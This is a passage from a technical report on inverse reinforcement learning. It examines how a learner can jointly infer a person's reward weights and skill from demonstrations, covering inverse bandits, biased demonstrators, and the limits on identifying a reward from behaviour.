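The negative correlation of −0.12 for reward weights is easier to interpret, because the cosine doesn't depend on the temperature scale. It suggests that clumsy drivers' extra actions didn't make up for the lower quality of each action. But the correlation is tiny, and differences between floors may also contribute to it. A floor with a long route to the goal lengthens every driver's episodes, and its arrangement of roads and restricted zones may also make the weights harder to infer.

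A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of the number of actions from the effect of the demonstrator's skill. The researchers could cut every demonstrator's runs to the same number of actions and compare skill levels at that length. They could also hold the temperature and floor fixed and vary how much of each run the learner sees. Measuring the error in log b would remove the problem of scale, because confusing 5 with 10 would count as much as confusing 0.05 with 0.1, whether the paper reports b or τ.

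### The regret measure favours clumsy drivers

Regret was the only measure on which results were better with longer episodes. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues calculate it by dividing the difference between the true and inferred soft values by a soft value, to put the results on a common scale.

The entropy bonus in a soft value grows in proportion to the temperature. For a clumsy driver, it can be much larger than anything the driver earns from roads or loses in restricted zones. Dividing by such a large number makes every mistake look small.

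Suppose a driver on the four-route floor is cautious, but the learner concludes that the driver is indifferent. The table gives the soft value at the start for two temperatures, assuming that the learner knows the temperature and that the divisor is the true soft value.

| | τ = 0.48 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value with the true, cautious weights | 0.06 | 12.2 |
| Soft value with the inferred, indifferent weights | 1.15 | 14.1 |
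| Difference divided by the true soft value | 17 | 0.16 |
| Points the robot loses by taking the wrong route | 1 | 1 |

No route on this floor is worth more than 0 to the cautious driver, so nearly all of the 12.2 is entropy bonus. The learner makes the same mistake about both drivers, and the robot loses one point in each case, but the divided measure is over 100 times as large for the skilled driver. The ratio is this large because the skilled driver's soft value happens to be close to zero, and it would be different on other floors. But on any floor where the driver has a choice of routes, the bonus outweighs the rewards once the temperature is high enough.

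High temperatures also produce long episodes, so the measure tends to give lower regret to people who take longer, whether or not their extra actions taught the learner anything. This effect alone could easily produce a correlation as small as −0.13.

Experts may still be less informative than other people. In the random walk, the best expert gave less relative information about b, mostly because each step was so predictable. The study's correlations don't show whether predictability or length was responsible in its simulations, though two of the three are evidence against length.

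### Six drivers, one run each

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied joint inference to the six people who each steered a robot once across a warehouse floor. The results show that the method runs on real driving, but they can't show how accurate it is, because nobody knows the drivers' true weights or temperatures. The roads each driver drew give some indication of what that person wanted, but not of how many extra steps the driver would accept to stay on a road.

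User 07, the driver who took 132 actions, is the clearest case of a run that fits two explanations. The driver may have been skilled and left the road deliberately because they didn't care about using roads. Or they may have been clumsy and didn't care about avoiding restricted zones, in which case leaving the road could have been a mistake. The reported temperature of 0.87 doesn't show that both explanations fit, so a robot that used it to decide how much help to offer would be relying on a compromise between two quite different kinds of driver.

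With so little data, uncertainty about preferences also blurs the estimate of skill. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a fixed b, but its approximation for the probability of an action shows why. When the learner is unsure of the gap in value between two actions, and that uncertainty has a standard deviation of σ, it predicts choices as if the person's rationality coefficient were

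b / √(1 + 3b²σ² / π²).

This can't exceed 1.8/σ, however large b is. If the learner estimates the gap as 1, with an uncertainty of 1, it expects a person with b = 5 to choose the apparently better action 84.6% of the time, and a person with b = 10 to do so 85.6% of the time. With no uncertainty about the gap, the figures would be 99.3% and 99.995%. A learner this unsure of the person's preferences can barely distinguish a good driver from an excellent one after seeing one action. Further actions help because the same weights have to explain all of them.

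For user 07, a second run on the same floor would have been useful. A skilled driver would probably have taken nearly the same path again, while a clumsy one would have made different mistakes. A new floor could have tested preferences more directly. Suppose a restricted zone lies between the start and the goal, with no roads nearby. If a skilled driver who cares about restricted zones would go around it 95% of the time, and a clumsy driver 40% of the time, one detour would multiply the odds in favour of the skilled explanation by 2.4, and one trip straight through would divide them by 12.

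### Skill that differs from feature to feature

All these calculations use a single level of skill for the whole task, but a person can be more careful about some aspects of a task than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup comes to the laptop, or they may mind but have been too occupied with everything else.

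To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient. The probability of a whole trajectory is then proportional to

exp(b₁θ₁φ₁ + b₂θ₂φ₂ + … + b_kθ_kφ_k),

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory. When bᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about θᵢ, and any weight fits them about equally well.

This makes joint inference harder and can affect the robot's behaviour. With a single b, the learner can't separate the overall size of the weights from skill, but it can still recover the direction of the weights, which is enough to find the best route. If each feature has its own b, the learner may be unable to recover the direction either. On the four-route floor, a driver who is indifferent to restricted tiles makes the same choices as one who hates them but never notices them. A robot that plans for the indifferent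 driver will take a route that the other driver would object to.

Merker and colleagues address this by having the robot ask questions. They first measure how much each feature varies across the initial demonstrations, assuming that people keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. They then consider every possible set of neglected features (2⁵ = 32 sets for five features), using a prior from a language model that favours sets containing features a person is likely to care about.

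The amount of variation that counts as high differs between features, so the researchers simulate trajectories for many different rewards and record how much each feature varies when the reward includes it and when it doesn't. They then compare the real demonstrations with these two distributions to find the most probable set of neglected features. The robot tells the person that it is uncertain about a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. When it then estimates the reward weights, it sets b separately for each feature in each batch of demonstrations, according to whether the person was attending to that feature.

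In a simulated tabletop task and a study with a physical robot arm, this method recovered rewards significantly better than asking at random or collecting more demonstrations without guidance. People also gave more informative corrections when the robot named the feature than when they had no guidance or only watched the robot's behaviour. So an extra demonstration can be more useful if the learner first identifies what the earlier ones left out, a difference that the number of episodes doesn't measure.

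The method needs at least two initial demonstrations because one run has no variation to measure. It couldn't have helped with user 07's single drive. A handful of demonstrations may still be too few. If a feature's measured variance follows the usual chi-squared distribution, its standard error is 71% of the true variance with five demonstrations and 32% with 20. The method could also miss a feature that had no chance to vary. If the laptop always sits at the far edge of the table, every trajectory passes it at about the same distance, and that consistency can look deliberate.

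Other recent methods, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), estimate a separate skill level for each of several demonstrators. They mainly aim to learn a good policy from mixed data, so they may succeed without accurately recovering anyone's reward weights.

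## When imperfect demonstrators reveal more, and when they reveal less

Several papers prove that imperfect demonstrators can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. An expert who always takes the best route never shows how much worse the other routes are, while someone who tries those routes and gives up on them might. But the proofs assume that the learner already knows something about the demonstrator's skill or way of choosing, which a learner doing joint inference would have to work out. The worked examples in this section are this report's own.

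### Watching someone find the best option

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) study a person who doesn't yet know which option is best. The setting is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, where each of several options gives random rewards around its own average. In each of T rounds, the person chooses an option and sees its reward, gradually settling on the one that seems best. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and has to estimate every option's average reward from a single sequence of choices. Guo and colleagues call this the *inverse bandit* problem.

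Adding the same amount to every payoff wouldn't change anyone's choices, so the observer is given the best option's average payoff, but not told which option it belongs to. Error is the average absolute difference between an option's estimated and true payoffs.

Their first theorem limits how accurate the observer can be. For options that pay either 0 or 1, with averages between 0.25 and 0.75,

error ≥ (1/16) × min(1, 1/√n),

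where n is the expected number of times the person tries the option in question, not the total number of rounds. For any such set of payoffs there is a second set that is hard to tell from it, and the limit applies to whichever of the two the observer's method handles worse. It holds for every method of estimation, even if the observer knows exactly how the person chooses.

If the person tries an option 4 times on average, the error can't be guaranteed to fall below 1/32, or 0.031. With 100 tries the limit is 1/160, or 0.006, so 25 times as many tries reduce it by a factor of five. Real errors will usually be larger. Even an observer who could see the payoffs of an option that pays half the time, and averaged them, would be off by about 0.19 after 4 tries and 0.04 after 100. The proof relies on the fact that an observer who sees only choices can't do better than one who also sees payoffs.

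The theorem implies that good learners are harder to learn from. In bandit problems, *regret* is what the demonstrator loses by not choosing the best option from the beginning, whereas policy regret is what the robot loses afterwards. If two options' averages differ by Δ, a demonstrator who tries the worse one n times has a regret of Δ × n on average. The lowest attainable error is therefore proportional to √(Δ / regret). With a gap of 0.25, someone who tries the worse option 100 times loses 25 points on average. Someone who tries it 4 times loses only 1, but the observer's lowest attainable error is five times as high.

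Standard learning methods try a worse option only about log T times in T rounds. Petriconi and colleagues point out that the lower limit on an observer's estimation error then falls in proportion to 1/√(log T). Watching such a learner for a million rounds instead of a thousand lowers that limit by only 29%.

### Exploration that reveals nothing

Trying bad options doesn't help the observer unless the payoffs influence how long the person keeps trying them. Guo and colleagues show this with *explore-then-commit*, a strategy in which the person chooses at random for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), then commits to whichever option has paid best. In a million rounds, that could mean 10,000 random choices, or about 5,000 tries of each of two options. The theorem's limit is then below 0.001, but the observer can't get close to it, because the random choices don't depend on what the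 options pay and the final commitment shows only which option looked better, not by how much.

In *successive elimination*, by contrast, the choices do depend on the payoffs. The person takes turns among the options still in play and keeps a running average for each. They drop an option once its average falls below the leader's by more than twice a margin of error,

C = √(2 log T / k),

where k is the number of turns each remaining option has had. An observer who knows this rule can see when the person drops an option, and can infer that the gap was about 2C at that moment. Over 10,000 rounds, an option dropped after 800 turns has an estimated gap of 0.30, and one dropped after 200 turns has an estimated gap of 0.61.

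With K options, this estimate has an error of at most a constant times √(log(n√K) / n). Apart from the logarithm, the error shrinks as fast as it would if the observer averaged the payoffs directly. Guo and colleagues prove the same for *upper-confidence-bound* learners, who always choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate. An estimate that ignores the timing of the choices and uses only how often the person chose each option has an error that doesn't shrink as T grows.

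In 100 simulated runs with two options, the squared error roughly halved when the demonstrator's regret doubled, as the theory predicts. With four options, the worst ones were the hardest to estimate, because the demonstrator abandoned them soonest. Guo and colleagues also simulated a search for the best way to charge a battery, using data based on real experiments. The estimates for 20 charging methods improved as the search went on, even though the observer saw only which method was tried at each step.

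This works only if the observer knows the demonstrator's learning rule. If it knows the rule but not the constant in the margin of error, it can still recover the gaps up to a common factor, which is enough to tell that one option is twice as bad as another. Guo and colleagues leave learners who randomise their choices, as people often do, to future work.

### Recovering what the learner believes

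Petriconi and colleagues study randomised learners, but their observer estimates a different quantity: how much worse the demonstrator currently believes each option to be, whether or not that belief is correct. The best-known randomised learner uses *Thompson sampling*, choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the payoffs so far.

For a family of learners close to Thompson sampling, the probability of choosing option a is

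q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a).

Here μ_a is the payoff the learner expects from option a, σ_a is its uncertainty about that payoff, v is an S-shaped curve such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. The observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the payoffs, so it can calculate σ_a from the record of choices. It then applies the inverse of v to q_a and multiplies by σ_a, which gives μ_a − κ. Subtracting this value for one option from the value for another removes κ and leaves the gap the learner believes exists between their payoffs. The recovered gaps are exact if the observer knows the exact choice probabilities.

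In practice the observer has to estimate those probabilities, and the inverse of v is very steep near 0 and 1. With the normal curve, mistaking a probability of 0.500 for 0.505 shifts the result by 0.0125 before multiplication by σ_a. An equal error, mistaking 0.010 for 0.005, shifts it by 0.25, or 20 times as much. As a learner becomes surer of its favourite, the probabilities of the other options fall towards 0, where the inverse is steep.

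Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only *relevant rounds*, in which the learner chose something other than its most-chosen option and both options had a probability of at least some threshold h. Their error measure E adds up the errors in the believed gaps over the relevant rounds, then divides by the total number of rounds. If every estimated probability is within η of the true one, and 2η < h ≤ 1/2, then

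E ≤ c × η × { [(√2 × s + 1) × √G + 2s] / √T + (m + 1) / T }.

In this bound, c is the steepest slope of the inverse curve between h − 2η and 1 − h + 2η, s is the standard deviation of the payoffs, and m is the number of rounds in which the learner didn't choose its most frequent option. G is the most information that T payoffs could provide about the options, and it grows roughly with log T. The bound assumes that the learner belongs exactly to this family and that its initial variance for each option is at most 1.

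Suppose there are four unrelated options, each with an initial variance of 1, and T = 20,000, s = 1, h = 0.2, η = 0.02 and m = 2,000. With the normal curve, c is 4.1, G is 17, and the bound on E is about 0.015. E counts every round outside the relevant set as an error of zero, so if only 400 of the 20,000 rounds were relevant, the average error within them could be as high as 0.76. Errors that large would make the estimates useless for believed gaps between 0 and 1.

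Petriconi and colleagues' simulations show the same problem. They used four options with average payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and ran each experiment 100 times. In one experiment, the learner updated its beliefs only after each batch of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, so the observer could estimate the choice probabilities by counting choices within a batch. Longer batches made these estimates more accurate. Raising the threshold made the inversion more stable but left fewer usable rounds. With 95% confidence, their guarantee puts every estimated probability within 0.094 of the true value for batches of 500 and within 0.043 for batches of 2,000. The threshold therefore has to be above about 0.19 for batches of 500 and 0.09 for batches of 2,000.

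In another experiment, the observer knew the exact probabilities used by Thompson sampling and two other standard learners over 2,000 rounds. Relevant rounds accumulated while the learners compared options and became rare once they had settled. After that, the error within relevant rounds stopped falling, but E kept falling because it was averaged over more and more rounds that contained no estimate.

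A person who improves with practice doesn't have a single rationality coefficient, and these results suggest that their early episodes could reveal the most about what they value. A joint learner that assumed a constant b couldn't use that information and would instead treat early exploration as a lack of skill.

### Biases that make preferences visible

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ask whether people who plan badly in a systematic way reveal more about their preferences than people who plan perfectly. They simulate biased people by changing one part of the planning calculation at a time. For example, a myopic person looks only a few steps ahead, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes.

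Their theoretical argument uses *mutual information*, which measures how much uncertainty about the reward would disappear if the learner knew the person's entire policy:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the policy is the set of probabilities with which the person would take each action in each state. Chan and colleagues consider a single choice between two actions. One action is worth θ, a whole number from 1 to N, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person picks the first whatever θ is, so their policy carries no information about θ. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−bθ)), which is different for every θ, so their policy identifies θ exactly and carries the maximum possible information, log N.

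However, a learner sees only the person's actions, not their policy. With four possible values of θ and b = 1, the person picks the better action 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time. The policy carries 2 bits of information, but a single action carries only 0.07 bits, so the learner needs at least 30 actions to collect 2 bits. With b = 10, the policy still carries 2 bits, but the person picks the worse action only about once in 22,000 tries if θ is 1, and about once in 500 million if θ is 2. No realistic set of demonstrations would distinguish these people from each other or from a perfectly rational one. A measure based on the whole policy can't detect this loss of Fisher information at high b.

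The proof also requires the learner to know b. The mistakes in this example reveal only the scale of the reward, which trades off against skill, so a learner that has to estimate both can't use the mistakes to identify θ.

The experiments provide better evidence because the learner works from a limited number of actions and the rewards differ in more than scale. The simplest environments were 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. Chan and colleagues recorded 3, 15 or 30 actions per demonstration regardless of how well the person planned, so skill couldn't affect the length. They measured accuracy with *log loss*, which is lower when the learner assigns a higher probability to the true reward.

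With 30 actions, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that led to better inference than rational planning. Moderate optimism worked best, followed by treating an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise with b = 10. The advantage over rational planning grew with the number of actions. But many other settings, especially the extreme ones, led to worse inference than rational planning, so the results don't show that people become more informative as they become more biased.

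The second environment, a small icy grid with holes and two rewards, shows how a bias can make preferences easier to infer. From some positions, a rational person walked around a hole towards the larger reward whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A myopic person, who could plan only five steps ahead, went for the smaller reward if it was worth anything. An observer could therefore tell whether the person valued the smaller reward only from the myopic person's route.

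The third environment was a driving simulator in which a car merges into a lane between two slower cars. Each driver gave one of four weights to keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when that weight was high enough, while those who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way at every weight.

| Measure | Plans 3 steps ahead | Plans 5 steps ahead | Plans 7 steps ahead |
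|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from the inferred weights | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely values for the speed weight, a learner that had seen no driving would have a log loss of 1.386. Compared with that baseline, the actual learner learned almost nothing about the speed weight from the most far-sighted driver. The last two rows come from a different inference method, which estimates all the weights at once. Return is scaled so that the best possible driving scores 1 and going straight on at a constant speed scores 0. Demonstrations from the driver who planned three steps ahead gave the most accurate weights, but those from the driver who planned five steps ahead led to the best driving. Even the weights inferred from the most far-sighted driver,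 with a cosine of only 0.35, produced a return of 0.856. The high cosines are weaker evidence of accurate inference than they appear, because Chan and colleagues started the search from the true weights.

These advantages exist only if the learner models the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree often avoided most of the damage. Real people have several biases at once, in unknown amounts, so the best results here are closer to an upper limit than to what we should expect in practice.

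### What a weaker expert adds to a perfect one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) keep the perfect expert and add less skilled ones. The learner knows a limit ξ on how much value each added expert loses compared with the perfect one, but doesn't assume that mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule. A reward is *feasible* if it makes the perfect expert's behaviour optimal and keeps every other expert's loss within their limit. The paper examines how many rewards remain feasible.

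In the earlier detour example, a perfect expert who took four extra steps to avoid a restricted zone revealed only that the penalty w was more than 4. Suppose another driver always cuts through the zone, and the learner knows this driver loses at most 6 points compared with the expert. That loss is w − 4, so w must lie between 4 and 10.

Poiani and colleagues give a similar example with two actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The perfect expert takes one action, which shows that its reward r₁ is at least as high as the other reward, r₂. A second expert takes the other action, which adds the condition r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. If ξ is 0.1, only 19% of the reward pairs allowed by the perfect expert remain feasible. If ξ is 0.5, 75% remain, and if ξ is 1, the second expert rules out nothing.

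The most useful extra expert therefore behaves differently from the perfect one but loses very little by doing so. The extra conditions apply only to actions that the weaker expert takes and the perfect one never does, so an expert who copies the perfect one adds nothing. An expert whose loss could be any size also adds nothing.

Poiani and colleagues find that estimating the smaller set is statistically harder than the same problem with one expert. The limit ξ must also be known in advance. Racing teams may know roughly how much slower their junior drivers are, but in joint inference, skill is one of the unknowns. Without ξ, the driver who cuts through the restricted zone could be losing 1 point or 5,000.

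### Decisions under uncertainty

A perfect expert can also reveal the size of a penalty if they sometimes have to act without knowing all the facts. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that preferences are easier to identify when a decision problem is more uncertain. The detour example shows why.

Suppose the markings on the floor have faded, and the driver judges that the zone ahead is restricted with probability q. Going around has a penalty of 4, and cutting through has an average penalty of q × w, so a perfect driver goes around whenever q is greater than 4/w. If the markings were clear, q would always be 0 or 1, and the driver's choices would show only that w is more than 4. With faded markings, the learner can look for the value of q at which the driver switches from cutting through to going around. If the driver switches at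 0.2, w is 20.

The number of trips this takes depends on how often q falls close to the switching point, c. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each trip has a probability ε of falling within ε below c, so n trips all miss that interval with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The same is true above c. The learner can therefore locate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

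n = log(2/δ) / ε trips.

At 95% confidence, that is 74 trips for ε = 0.05 and 369 for ε = 0.01. An ε of 0.01 puts w between about 19 and 21. If values of q near the switching point were ten times rarer, the learner would need ten times as many trips. These figures assume that the learner knows q on every trip as accurately as the driver does.

A clumsy driver is less helpful here. Suppose the log odds of going around are 20 × (q − c), and the learner knows the factor of 20. Estimating c to within ±0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 80 trips, hardly more than with the perfect driver, but estimating it to within ±0.01 takes about 2,000. Making the estimate five times as precise takes 25 times as many trips with the clumsy driver, but only five times as many with the perfect one. So mistakes help the learner measure the penalty when the markings are clear, because nothing else reveals its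 size, but they make the estimate less precise when the driver's uncertainty already reveals it.

### Why skill sometimes helps

Ghosal and colleagues report evidence in favour of skilled demonstrators. They compared three types of feedback: a demonstration, a *comparison*, in which the person picks the better of two routes, and an emergency stop, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. For each type, they calculated how much the robot could expect to learn about the reward from one answer to its best possible question, with the person's rationality coefficient, b, the same for all three. Demonstrations were the most informative when b was high, but comparisons were when it was low.

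A comparison can reveal more about the reward than a demonstration, even though it offers the person only two routes and a demonstration lets them choose among all possible routes. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the number of routes available. If most routes reveal little about the reward, a clumsy person will often end up on one of them, and a well-chosen comparison leaves those routes out.

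Suppose a person can choose among 16 routes. Their favourite is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The learner knows that the favourite is one of four equally likely candidates, so it has 2 bits of uncertainty. It can ask for a demonstration, which is a choice among all 16 routes, or for a comparison between two of the candidates.

| Skill | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
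| Low (b = 0.69) | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| High (b = 2.08) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 2 | 0.5 |

The low-skill person demonstrates one of the 12 irrelevant routes 71% of the time, and the learner gains nothing from those demonstrations. A perfect person's demonstration identifies the favourite immediately, but their answer to a comparison gives only half a bit of information, because half the time neither route is the favourite and they have to pick at random. The two types of feedback are equally informative when b is about 1.6.

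In this example, greater skill always makes the answer more informative, but in Chan and colleagues' proof, perfect skill removes all the information. The two cases differ in whether the best choice depends on the unknown part of the reward. Each candidate favourite here has its own best route, so a perfect choice identifies the favourite. In the proof, the same action is best for every value of θ, so only mistakes can reveal the correct value. Both cases can occur on the same floor. A skilled driver's detour may show at once that they care about restricted zones, while only occasional mistakes, near-ties or uncertain markings show how much they care.

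Length affects these comparisons too. Chan and colleagues fixed the number of actions in their random worlds, and Guo and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, so their demonstrators couldn't supply extra evidence by taking longer. When an episode ends at the goal, a clumsy person takes more actions and so supplies more evidence. In the walk to a goal ten steps away, someone who went the right way 60% of the time took enough extra steps that their episodes were about as informative about b as those of someone who went the right way 99% of the time.

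Ghosal and colleagues measure information per answer and leave the time and effort each answer takes to future work. Including them could change which type of feedback is better. If the high-skill person in the table needs ten times as long to demonstrate a route as to compare two, comparisons provide about seven times as much information per minute, even though each one provides less. Because the ranking per answer reverses between low and high skill, a robot needs a rough estimate of a person's skill to choose which type of feedback to request.

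## What more episodes cannot correct

Extra episodes don't help distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour. When the learner's model leaves out the true explanation, extra episodes can even do harm by making the learner more certain of a wrong one.

### Caring more looks like being more skilled

The trade-off between reward weights and skill follows from the choice rule. Write U for b × Q and W for b × V, and multiply both soft-value equations by b. They become

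U(s, a) = (b × θ) · φ(s, a) + γ × E[W(s′)]

W(s) = log Σ exp(U(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(U(s, a)) / Σ exp(U(s, a′)).

The weights and b now appear only as the product b × θ. Doubling every weight and halving b leaves that product the same, so every action probability stays the same in every state of every floor. Unlimited episodes can determine the product, but not how it divides into preferences and skill.

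To report a skill level, the learner has to fix the scale of the weights by convention, for example by making their absolute values sum to 1. (The plain sum won't work because it is zero for someone who likes roads exactly as much as they dislike restricted zones.) Under this convention, the cautious driver with weights (1, −2) and b = 0.69 has weights (0.33, −0.67) and b = 2.08, which was the value for high skill in the earlier examples, even though the driving hasn't changed.

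The convention can also change whether this cautious driver counts as more skilled than an indifferent one with weights (1, 0) and b = 1.80.

| Convention | Cautious driver's b | Indifferent driver's b |
|---|---|---|
| Road weight equals 1 | 0.69 | 1.80 |
| Weight vector has length 1 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 2.08 | 1.80 |

If two people's weights point in the same direction, these conventions all rank the two people in the same order. But the person with twice the b may be twice as reliable, or may care twice as much about the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call rescaling a reward unproblematic because it doesn't change the order of anyone's preferences. Rescaling is unproblematic for a robot that only has to pick a route, but not for someone who wants to compare drivers.

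One way to avoid the problem is to compare people by one minus the normalised regret from the stopping test, calculated for each person instead of the robot. Doubling the weights doubles both the numerator and denominator of the normalised regret, so the score doesn't depend on the scale chosen by convention. On the floor with four routes, the cautious driver scores 61% and the indifferent one 56%, though these scores would be different on another floor.

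### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

Scale isn't the only thing that behaviour leaves open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given set of choice probabilities when the learner knows the temperature τ. All of them have the form

r(s, a) = τ × log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)],

where v assigns any number at all to each state. Whatever v is, someone with this reward behaves in exactly the observed way, and v turns out to be their soft value. With 100 tiles and four commands, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The choice probabilities supply only 300, because the four probabilities on each tile must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per tile.

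Suppose the learner adds five points for entering one tile on the robot's floor and subtracts five for leaving it. Every complete route keeps the same total, so the driver's choices can't provide evidence against the change. Feature weights exclude this kind of change because they treat all tiles of a type alike, but they can still be ambiguous. If every restricted tile is also wet, only the sum of the weights for restricted and wet tiles affects behaviour, and the learner needs a floor with some dry restricted tiles to separate them.

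Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best behavior in the endless tasks that Cao and colleagues study, but it can in episodes that end at a goal. In the walk to a goal ten steps away, each step carried a penalty of half a unit. Adding half a unit to every step's reward would cancel that penalty, so wandering would no longer lower the total reward.

### What a second environment adds

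Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can determine a reward up to a constant by watching people with that reward act in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. The learner needs the second environment or discount factor to distinguish between what a person gets from an action now and what they expect to get later.

Suppose a driver prefers the command "right" to "left" by one unit. They may like the command itself, perhaps because that lever is easier to push, or they may like what lies to the right. On a slippery floor, each command sends the robot the wrong way a quarter of the time, which halves the difference in where the two commands lead. If the driver now prefers "right" by only 0.7, then

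liking for the command + liking for the place = 1

liking for the command + ½ × liking for the place = 0.7.

The place therefore accounts for 0.6 of the original preference and the command for 0.4.

Cao and colleagues point out that this calculation is sensitive to measurement error when the environments are too similar. If the robot slipped only one time in twenty, the same error in measuring the two preferences would cause five times the error in the answer, and the learner would need 25 times as many episodes to get the same accuracy.

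The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the temperature. If the driver is clumsier on the slippery floor, or if a different person is driving, the two measured preferences are on different scales and subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The theorem also requires the reward to depend only on the state and the command. Cao and colleagues cite an older result by Ng and others that a bonus for entering a state, matched by a suitable penalty for leaving it, does not change which behaviour is best in any environment. So if the reward can depend on where the robot lands, changing the floor won't reveal such a bonus.

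An unknown discount factor causes a similar problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a small test domain in which the learner saw two experts who shared a reward but planned over different horizons. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward explained both experts' behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

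A learner that can design its own environments can infer more about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner able to choose how every action moves the demonstrator between states needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. According to Cao and colleagues, the reward's scale and a constant still remain undetermined, so the result doesn't establish how skilled the demonstrator is.

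Even one environment can be enough if the person is working to a deadline. The last move before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and the known value of the final position, so it is much easier to interpret than an earlier move. Suppose the robot can stand still on its starting tile, can reach every tile within eight moves, and never slips. Cao and colleagues' result then implies that a deadline of nine moves is long enough to determine an unchanging reward up to a constant, given unlimited episodes and a known temperature. This works only if the driver knows about the deadline and plans for it, so an observer can't get the same benefit by simply stopping the recording after nine moves.

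### Preferences or irrationality?

These theorems all assume that the learner knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*, and they show that even if the learner knows a person's behaviour completely, any reward fits it, because some planner turns that reward into exactly that behaviour.

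Consider a driver who always goes around restricted zones. The obvious explanation is that the driver dislikes the zones and plans well, but several others fit equally well:

- The driver has no preferences and is following a fixed routine.
- The driver's only preference is for making exactly the moves they make.
- The driver loves restricted zones and always picks the worst route by their own standards.

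Watching the driver on more floors doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because each can fit whatever the driver does next. The choice between them matters a great deal for a robot meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible regret.

Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, a few extra instructions convert a program for the driver's behaviour into the fixed routine or the preference for one's own moves, so these explanations are among the simplest available. They conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is longer, because it has to specify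 which choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. They support this with examples such as the difficulty of quantifying known biases.

Critics have disputed that step. Human behaviour is complicated, so even the shortest explanation that generates it may be very long. The argument may also apply too broadly. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe by putting every event into the initial conditions and leaving the laws of physics empty, yet nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

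I think these objections weaken the argument about degenerate explanations, but they don't apply to the driver who loves restricted zones and plans backwards. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a couple of instructions, so this explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, however long the sensible one is. The comparison with physics also fails when somebody has to act. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for anyone who only wants predictions. But two accounts of a driver's preferences can predict the same driving and still imply opposite instructions for a robot.

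People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, or assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a learner needs some too.

The Boltzmann model assumes that b is not negative, which rules out people who systematically work against themselves. Without this assumption, the same behavior could come from a driver with weights θ = (1, −2) and b = 2.08 or from one with weights (−1, 2) and b = −2.08, because b × θ is the same for both. The assumption is easy to accept for someone steering a robot. The model also assumes that all of a person's mistakes are random noise of one kind, which is harder to accept.

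Laidlaw and Russell make a less demanding assumption, that people are irrational only in ignoring some of the available information and make the best decisions they can with the rest. An emergency doctor might do this when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the cases are uncertain enough, the learner can recover exactly how the doctor weighs treating someone unnecessarily against missing a heart attack. If a smoothness condition also holds, it can do this without knowing in advance which information the doctor ignores.

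### Setting skill too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues advise that a designer who can't estimate b accurately should err on the low side. They support this with three propositions:

1. If the person is perfect, the true reward is a best-fitting reward whatever b the learner assumes.
2. The higher the assumed b, the more confident the learner becomes.
3. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed b rises.

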